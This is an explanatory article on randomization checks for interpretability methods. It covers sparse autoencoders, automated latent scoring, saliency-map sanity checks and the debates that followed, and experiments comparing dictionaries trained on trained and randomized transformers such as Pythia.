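# Randomization checks for sparse autoencoders and other mechanistic interpretability methods

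## Sparse autoencoders, their scores, and the idea of a null model

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until the network does its task well. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, and the weights come without labels, so researchers have developed methods for finding structure that people can understand. A popular one is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into a large set of separate signals, many of which a person can describe in a few words.

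A randomization check tests an interpretability method. A researcher replaces the network's weights, the method's own parts, the data or the labels with random values, runs the method again, and compares the two results. If the method finds as much structure in the randomized version as in the original, its result on the original is poor evidence of what the network learned. In 2018, several methods for drawing saliency maps (pictures that mark which parts of an image mattered to a classifier) failed checks of this kind, and researchers have since applied them to sparse autoencoders and related methods.

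### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

An activation is a value that a network computes while processing a particular input. Most interpretability methods analyze activations because, unlike weights, they change from one input to the next.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After layer L, the stream at a given token is

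r = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

where e is the embedding and each o is one layer's contribution. In small models this vector has hundreds of dimensions, in large ones tens of thousands.

Trying to understand a network one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

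In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times in five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

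This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour. A threshold can filter that out if nothing else is active. But if a neighbour is also active at strength 1, both readings are 1.31. Rare features are seldom active together, so the arrangement is worthwhile when features are sparse. High-dimensional spaces have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

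### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose superposition does describe real language models. Then each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that attempts this by learning to rebuild activations from a few active hidden units:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

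Here x is an activation vector with d numbers in it. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix W_enc, adds an offset b_enc and applies a function f, often one that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU). The result z has n numbers, usually many more than d, and each of its entries is a latent, which researchers hope stands for one concept. The decoder then multiplies z by W_dec and adds a second offset to give x̂, the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Written out, x̂ is b_dec plus z₁ times the first direction, plus z₂ times the second, and so on, with most of the z's at zero. (Many papers subtract an offset from x before encoding, which only amounts to a different choice of b_enc.)

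Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term penalizes the sum of the latents' activation sizes, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Without this second term, a wide enough autoencoder could copy its input, and its latents would not represent anything in particular.

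The ratio n/d is the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using expansion factors from 1 to 256, the largest giving 131,072 latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mostly used a factor of 64. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on one token. In one set of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model, with about 131,000 latents each, L0 ranged from 30 to 66 depending on the layer, so more than 99.9% of the latents were inactive on a typical token.

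The penalty in the loss is an imperfect proxy for L0 because it depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so it pushes every activation towards zero. The TopK autoencoder avoids this by keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero. Its loss is the squared error alone, and its L0 is fixed at k. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the idea and tested it on image datasets. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI, where the largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applies it to reasoning models.

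Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. An autoencoder that outputs the mean every time scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If the autoencoder's error is a fifth of what guessing the mean would give, the explained variance is 0.8.

Neither number measures how good the latents are. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely through the whole space, but would be uninteresting. Their paper also shows how much a score depends on its baseline. Researchers often replace a language model's activations with the reconstruction, measure how much worse its predictions get, and compare that with the effect of setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the 16-million-latent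 autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But zeroing the residual stream harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Measured against language models trained with less compute, GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

### Scoring a latent's description

Researchers want to know whether the latents mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, too many to read by hand, so a language model does it. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts where that latent is active. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed the original version in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a description of a neuron, then used only that description to estimate how strongly the neuron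 would fire on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the estimated and actual activations. Cost limits this "simulation" method to a few examples per neuron.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper pipeline, and Heap and colleagues based theirs on it. The pipeline runs the language model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens and records which latents fire where. For each latent, it then collects 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active, marks the active tokens, and asks a second language model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of what they have in common. Finally, a scorer model receives the description and a set of other passages, and has to identify the ones where the latent fired. In the main experiments, this set contained 100 passages where the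 latent fired and 100 where it did not.

Many pipelines show only the passages where a latent fired most strongly, and these tend to yield narrow descriptions. For one latent, they produced a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activation showed that the latent also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader description raised accuracy on one scoring task from 0.8 to 0.95.

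The scorer commonly performs one of two tasks. In detection, it sees whole passages and must identify which ones activate the latent. Given the description "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should accept a sentence about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer must judge whether they are the tokens that activate the latent. For the same description, it should accept marks on "tight end" in the Gronkowski sentence and reject marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches.

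Fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One latent that fired on linking verbs such as "is needed" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because its description identified the right kind of word but gave almost no information about the passages where it occurs. Paulo and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of descriptions and found that fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

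A pipeline can report the result as accuracy or as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen active example above a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the description helped no more than guessing at random. Accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive examples has the same chance level. Paulo and colleagues measured this baseline by giving latents random descriptions, which scored a median of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. Real descriptions of trained autoencoders' latents scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

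A description can score highly and still be inaccurate. Gao and colleagues report a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score under the older simulation method, although it also covers every other use of the word. Even an accurate description would leave open whether the latent reflects anything the network learned.

### Probes, circuits and interchange interventions

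Researchers have also applied randomization checks to three other tools. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's activations. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained one-input probes on 61 yes-or-no datasets to see whether any single latent tracked each dataset's property.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. A simple example is the direct path from a token's embedding to the output, which helps a transformer predict "Obama" after "Barack".

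An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network plays a claimed causal role by replacing that part's internal state on one input with its state on another. For example, if a component holds the first number in an addition, copying its state from a run on 5 + 4 into a run on 3 + 4 should change the answer from 7 to 9.

Probes find correlations, while interventions test causes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the difference with smoke, which is a sign of fire when we observe it but not necessarily when we make it with a smoke machine.

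### The null model

Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover after taking a new drug. That is less impressive if 55 of another 100 patients recover after taking a sugar pill. The placebo copies everything about the treatment except the active ingredient, so it shows how many recoveries to expect without that ingredient.

A null model for an interpretability method is a randomized counterpart of the thing under study. Running the method on it shows what results the method gives when the property of interest is absent. For a claim about learning, the null model keeps the architecture, the input text and the whole scoring pipeline but removes the training. This tests whether the method would have given the same results if the network had learned nothing.

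Sparse autoencoders are especially open to that question because, as Bricken and colleagues note, their training doesn't use a direction's effect on the model's output. The autoencoder only learns a sparse way to reconstruct the vectors it is given, whatever their source. If the text or the architecture already gives those vectors a sparse structure, the autoencoder can find it even if the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

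As a null model, Paulo and colleagues ran the scoring pipeline on a TopK autoencoder still at its random starting weights. Its median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, a little above those for random descriptions and well below those for trained autoencoders. Because the language model was still trained, this comparison cannot show whether its training mattered. Testing that requires randomizing the language model and training a new autoencoder on it. Heap and colleagues did this, and in many settings the fuzzing scores came close to those for the trained language model.

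*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) frames the comparison as a statistical hypothesis test. (The title alludes to a brain-imaging demonstration in which a careless analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish.) One chooses a statistic, such as the mean AUROC, and computes it on the real network and on many null models from the same randomized family. If the real network were no different from its nulls, it would score higher than all of 19 null models only one time in 20. The paper lists several ways to build the family, including randomizing all the weights, reinitializing single blocks, rotating the representations at random, taking checkpoints from partway through training, and shuffling labels. Each destroys something different, so the right choice depends on the claim under test.

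## How randomization tests were applied to saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap of importance scores, usually one for each pixel of a photograph, that shows what mattered to a classifier (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). These scores can't be checked against correct ones, because there is no record of which pixels a network relied on. Researchers often preferred the methods whose maps looked best.

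The simplest method uses the gradient, which for each pixel is the rate at which the score for a class (say, "junco", a small bird) changes as the pixel's value changes. Software computes it by working backwards through the network from the output. The other common methods adjust or combine gradients:

| Method | Importance assigned to a pixel |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The gradient of the class score at that pixel |
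| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's value |
| Integrated Gradients | The average gradient along a path from a baseline image (often all black) to the input, times the pixel's difference from the baseline |
| SmoothGrad | The average of the maps for many noisy copies of the image |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back |
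| Grad-CAM | A coarse map from the last convolutional layer, with each channel weighted by its average gradient |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The Grad-CAM map times the guided backpropagation map |

Guided backpropagation tends to produce cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. In 2018, a group mostly at Google Brain found a way to test whether the cleaner pictures are also better explanations.

### Randomizing the weights

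In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) first tested whether a saliency map depends on the network's weights. They computed the map for an image on a trained network, replaced trained weights with random ones, recomputed the map for the same image, and measured how similar the two maps were. A map that stays the same is no use for tasks such as debugging the network.

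Their example is a linear function of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the gradient map shows the weights. If the trained weights are 3 and −1, the map is (3, −1). Replacing them with random weights of −0.5 and 2 changes the map to (−0.5, 2), so the gradient passes the randomization test.

Gradient × input behaves differently. At the input (4, 0), the trained function gives the map (12, 0) and the random one gives (−2, 0). Both maps put all the importance on x₁, because x₂ is zero and anything times zero is zero. If we then drop the signs and rescale each map so that its largest value is 1, as plotting code often does, both become (1, 0). The pictures are now identical even though the weights have nothing in common. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result on a linear function. (The paper's derivation has an extra factor of one half, apparently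 a slip, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of trained networks in several ways. They reinitialized the whole network at once. In cascading randomization, they started with the output layer and randomized one more layer at a time, moving toward the input, until every weight was random. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a map depended on.

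The largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, whose weights were randomized in 17 blocks. The tests also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same findings.

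"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by importance and compares the rankings, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One keeps the signs of the pixel values and the other uses absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps using their means, variances and covariance. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of local brightness changes in each map. These gradients are changes across the picture, unrelated to the network's gradients.

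A high similarity score is only informative if unrelated maps score low. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by comparing gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four average scores were within 0.002 of zero. Pairs of noise images also scored close to zero, and their highest average was 0.078, on the HOG measure.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomized. Randomizing single layers gave the same pattern. The researchers also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from skeletal X-rays. Its map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from its map for a completely random network.

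Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, it stayed high, and the bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomized. SmoothGrad passes according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that discusses these results, though its map comes to look something like the output of a noisy edge detector and never becomes pure noise.

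### Randomizing the labels

The data randomization test uses a network trained on labels that have no relationship to the images. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2, and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of its training examples. It had to memorize the examples to do this, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

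Unlike a network with random weights, this null model has been trained and fits its data. It lacks only the real relation between images and labels. If a saliency map stays the same when the network is retrained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still assigned positive importance to most of the digit. In Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps, many attributions changed sign, but the digit's shape remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst judging these maps by eye could easily mistake them for legitimate explanations.

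### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector highlights sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. The maps from Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the methods that failed the randomization tests, were among the most similar.

An edge detector would outline the bird in a photo even if the network had classified the photo as "truck". A saliency map that highlights edges can still be persuasive, because edges often coincide with the object. When the network classifies the photo as "bird" and the map outlines the bird, we naturally conclude that the network relied on the bird.

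A network with a single convolutional layer shows how edges get into a gradient map. Its 3 × 3 filter, with nine weights w, slides across a grey image x. The results go through a ReLU, and the network's output is the sum of what is left. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂output/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl, with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding positions are switched on.

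In an area of uniform grey, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so either all nine positions are on or none are. The gradient is the sum of the nine weights if they are on and zero if they are off, and it is constant across the area. Near an edge, some positions can be on and others off, which gives a partial sum and a visible line in the map. An untrained, random filter also produces edges in the map, because the effect comes from the convolution and the ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues only guessed that this extends to deeper networks.

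### Signs, zeros and the shape of the input

The first objection came before the full paper. In a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues claimed that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar explanations. In a note on the workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the numerical similarity for Integrated Gradients, which they had helped invent, to two choices in the analysis.

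One was taking absolute values, which hides whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The other was including pixels that are zero in both maps. Integrated Gradients always gives zero to a pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image gets zero whatever the weights are. Shared zeros inflate rank correlation. Two vectors that are zero in the same half of their positions and have random positive values elsewhere have a rank correlation above 0.8.

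When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped from nearly 1.0 to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. It did not drop further because both maps still contain the image as a factor. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of about 0.42, so we'd expect about 0.4 if the weights had no effect on the similarity. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs and included all pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

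I find this convincing for the scores, and the later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports signed and unsigned results separately. But Sundararajan and Taly tested only one method on one dataset, and they didn't claim to show that saliency maps are trustworthy. They also agreed that the pictures need more work, since people look at those and not the scores. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They also checked text classifiers and found that the conclusions for images don't transfer directly to text.

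### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that on MNIST, similar maps for a trained and a random network reveal little about the saliency method. Each image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for the random network may well do the same. They suspected that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs tend to show one centred object.

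They argued that the task confounds comparisons between trained and random networks. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests the map on, so a comparison on a single task mixes the effect of the network with the effect of the images. To separate the two, they compared networks across several tasks, including artificial ones in which a trained network should attend to something a random network would not single out.

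In one task, they deleted the bottom half from 50% of the MNIST images and trained a network to spot which images were damaged. On undamaged digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one. In another task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the change and another to identify the digit. With both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, the maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

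They also paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and always took the label from the photograph belonging to one group of five classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% test accuracy. Its maps covered only the photograph that determined the label, while maps for a random network covered both.

The evidence is a set of example maps, but it is enough to refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, since that takes only one task where the map depends on the network. It doesn't justify using the method on ordinary photographs, where a user still can't tell a trained network's map from a random one's. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded, I think correctly, that if both methods pass once the task is well designed, the test is too weak a reason to choose one over the other.

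Whether a method passes a randomization test can depend on the network as well as the images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs, and scored by eye how much the maps changed after randomization. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, but on Faster R-CNN guided backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. Guided backpropagation scored higher on EfficientDet-D0 partly because that network has no ReLUs, so the method has no negative values to remove at them and reduces to the plain gradient. Faster R-CNN produced checkerboard patterns that raised SSIM even as the pattern shifted across the image. The scores are based on only 15 images.

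### Noise and top-down randomization

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. In an occlusion test, one replaces the regions that a map ranks highest with blurred patches and records how much the network's score for the class drops. A good map should find the regions that matter, so the score should drop quickly. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among contributing units, clearly beat the three gradient-based methods. Randomization had ranked them the other way round. (Several of these authors, Binder included, had helped to develop LRP.)

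One cause is the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies two factors, and the one that matters here is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. The lower the similarity, the better the result on a randomization test, so a "method" that drew random dots would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage that has nothing to do with being faithful to the network.

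The other cause is the cascading procedure. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers keep their trained weights. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay dominant as they pass through random layers. For example, if one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other and contributes positively to a unit above, we can calculate from a result Binder and colleagues proved about random weights that the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds the stronger group's only about 3% of the time.

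Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so there was no reason to expect its explanation to change much.

They concluded that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomization affects a map, not to rank methods that pass. They did not dispute that changing the weights should eventually change the explanation. The argument about surviving layers also does not explain why guided backpropagation failed in 2018, since its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Occlusion also has a problem, because a partly blurred photograph is an unusual input.

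### Repairs, and the tests in 2025 and 2026

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these faults. They recommended randomizing from the input layer upwards, or all layers at once, and proposed two new versions of the test.

The smooth version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before the comparison, which reduces the effect of noise in the maps. The gradient methods' SSIM scores rose sharply, meaning they did worse, while guided backpropagation's barely changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, another image classifier.

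The efficient version compares no pictures at all. It sorts a map's values into bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is higher when values are spread more evenly across the bins. The score is

(ξ after full randomization − ξ before) / ξ before

If the entropy goes from 3.0 to 3.6, the score is 0.2. A map of pure noise has about the same entropy each time and scores about zero, so noise no longer ranks first automatically. On this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. In some settings, though, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP ranked below random maps.

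Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the randomization tests themselves, scoring each version from 0 to 1 on whether its results stay stable under trivial disturbances and change under serious ones. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, the original test never scored highest, but many margins were small and no version scored above 0.74. All ten saliency methods changed to some degree under randomization, so all ten pass if the test is treated as yes-or-no. Adebayo and colleagues, however, saw no change in guided backpropagation. The different networks and measures may both contribute to the disagreement.

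The tests are still used despite this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomization as a standard measure of fidelity. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies it top-down, bottom-up and one layer at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient, but cites the failure of guided backpropagation as the best-known result.

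*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a supplementary check, citing the problems with top-down randomization. Its own method, SplitLRP, produced almost the same map after the top three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, with similarities of 0.99 on HOG and 1.00 on rank correlation. With every convolutional layer still trained, it is hard to say how much the map should have changed, or whether this counts as a failure.

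Whether a method passes can still depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in explanation kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomization, which looks like a clear failure. But the overlap between the most important 10% of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are smooth and never negative. For instance, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) rank their three patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

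The original worry about edges also remains. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper reruns the whole method on a fully random network with 100 ImageNet images. The maps from the trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped in only 4% of their combined area.

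A readable description of a sparse autoencoder latent can look convincing, but it could come from the text, much as the outline of a bird in a saliency map comes from the photograph. The null model also needs scrutiny because an autoencoder, unlike a saliency method, is trained afresh on the random network. If that network still passes its input along nearly intact, the autoencoder may find plenty of real structure.

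## Randomizing the network: dictionaries trained on untrained transformers

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a second dictionary on a network with scrambled weights, using the same kind of text, to find out how much the text itself contributed to the readability of their latents.

### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

The original network was a small one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens. In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct the MLP's activations. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents.

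They made the random version by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, −1) might become one with rows (0, 3) and (−1, 0). The shuffled network contains the same numbers as the trained one, so any systematic difference between the two dictionaries must come from how training arranged the weights.

Many latents in the shuffled network's dictionary fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not explain these in a way that made much sense.

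The median automated score, however, was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. Anthropic's language model Claude 2 wrote a description of each latent from about 49 examples, then used the description to predict the latent's activations on about 60 new ones. Each latent's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The appendix to the paper explains why. A latent counts as single-token if the same token has the largest activation in all 20 examples from the top of the latent's range. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and they fired more consistently on the same token, even when they fired weakly. A language model can then predict the activations from a description such as "the word 'nature'", so these latents got very high scores. The shuffled network's other latents scored about as badly as individual neurons, and below the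 comparable latents from the trained network. There were enough single-token latents to make the shuffled network's median score high despite the low scores of the rest.

Two other measures favoured the trained network. For one, a researcher on the study rated latents by hand on a scale of up to 14 points, without knowing which network they came from. The shuffled network's latents fell into two clusters, one at zero and one above zero but below the trained network's latents. Part of that gap comes from the scale, because 3 of the 14 points depend on whether a latent's effect on the network's output makes sense, and a shuffled network's latents can't earn them.

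The other measure was based only on a latent's effects on the output. Claude received a latent's description and 100 tokens, and had to pick out the 50 that the latent makes more likely to come next from 50 chosen at random. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The median was 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for its individual neurons and 0.5 for the shuffled network's latents. The shuffled network was bound to score at chance, since its output weights are scrambled too and a latent for "nature" promotes an arbitrary set of tokens. The 0.74 is still evidence about the trained network, because the autoencoder's training ignores effects on the output, so a sensible effect has to come from the network.

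Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. They also thought the extra single-token latents were consistent with dictionary learning picking up features of the dataset. Both conclusions seem fair for this network, but single-token latents are easy to find in a one-layer transformer because its neurons read a vector only one step away from the token's embedding. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether such latents would still appear after many random layers.

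### Five versions of each Pythia model

Heap and colleagues ran the comparison on much deeper networks. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the weights as they stood before any training. The models in the study have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights). For each model, the researchers trained autoencoders on five versions of the network:

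| Condition | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | As trained |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step-0 | As at initialization | As at initialization |
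| Control | As trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

The random values all come from Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. Networks that keep their trained embeddings also keep their trained unembedding, the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a prediction of the next token.

The step-0 network is the most literal null model because it is untrained. But training changes the size of the weights, which affects how fast the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a trained network might differ from its step-0 version because of weight size alone. Re-randomizing rules this out by keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. By several measures, most visibly the total activation of the latents in the larger models, the re-randomized networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did.

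The version that keeps its trained embeddings still contains some learned structure. Trained embeddings tend to place related words near each other, and the random layers above receive that arrangement as input. The version with random embeddings removes this arrangement and keeps only a distinct, fixed vector for each token.

The control removes even the consistent link between a word and its input vector. The word "vegetables" gets one random vector in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next, so nothing in the network's input identifies it as the same word. The layers keep their trained weights, so the control is not a null model for learning. It shows how latents score when they have nothing consistent to respond to, and Heap and colleagues expected those scores to be at chance.

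They trained the TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public text dataset. Each autoencoder had an expansion factor of 64 and k = 32. The largest model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so each of its autoencoders had 262,144 latents, of which 32 were active on any one token. They trained an autoencoder at every layer of the small models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. They then drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. They also report detection scores, which follow the same pattern.

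### How the random networks scored

The AUROC curves for the trained and random networks are close together, while the control's is near chance. The paper shows this mostly in plots, but for the largest model it also lists two randomly sampled latents per layer with their scores, 16 per condition. These scores average 0.85 for the trained network, between 0.84 and 0.87 for each of the three random networks, and 0.49 for the control.

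Sixteen latents are too few for a precise comparison. The trained network's 16 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. With that spread, even in the full samples of 100 latents per autoencoder, a gap of less than about 0.03 between two averages would be hard to tell from chance. "Similar" in this experiment therefore means within a few hundredths, while the control differs by more than 0.3.

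Every condition that scored well gave each token a fixed embedding, and the control did not. The control scored at chance despite its trained layers, while the fully random networks scored like the trained network. The fuzzing score therefore depended heavily on whether a token had the same embedding each time it occurred, and very little on whether the network had learned anything.

Scores rose with model size in every condition except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that the larger autoencoders have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores fell from early layers to late ones.

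The pattern held when the researchers varied the set-up. They repeated part of the experiment with 1 billion training tokens, ten times the usual number, and ran the smallest model with five random seeds. On the 160-million-parameter model, the conditions kept their relative order across expansion factors from 16 to 128 and k values of 16 and 32.

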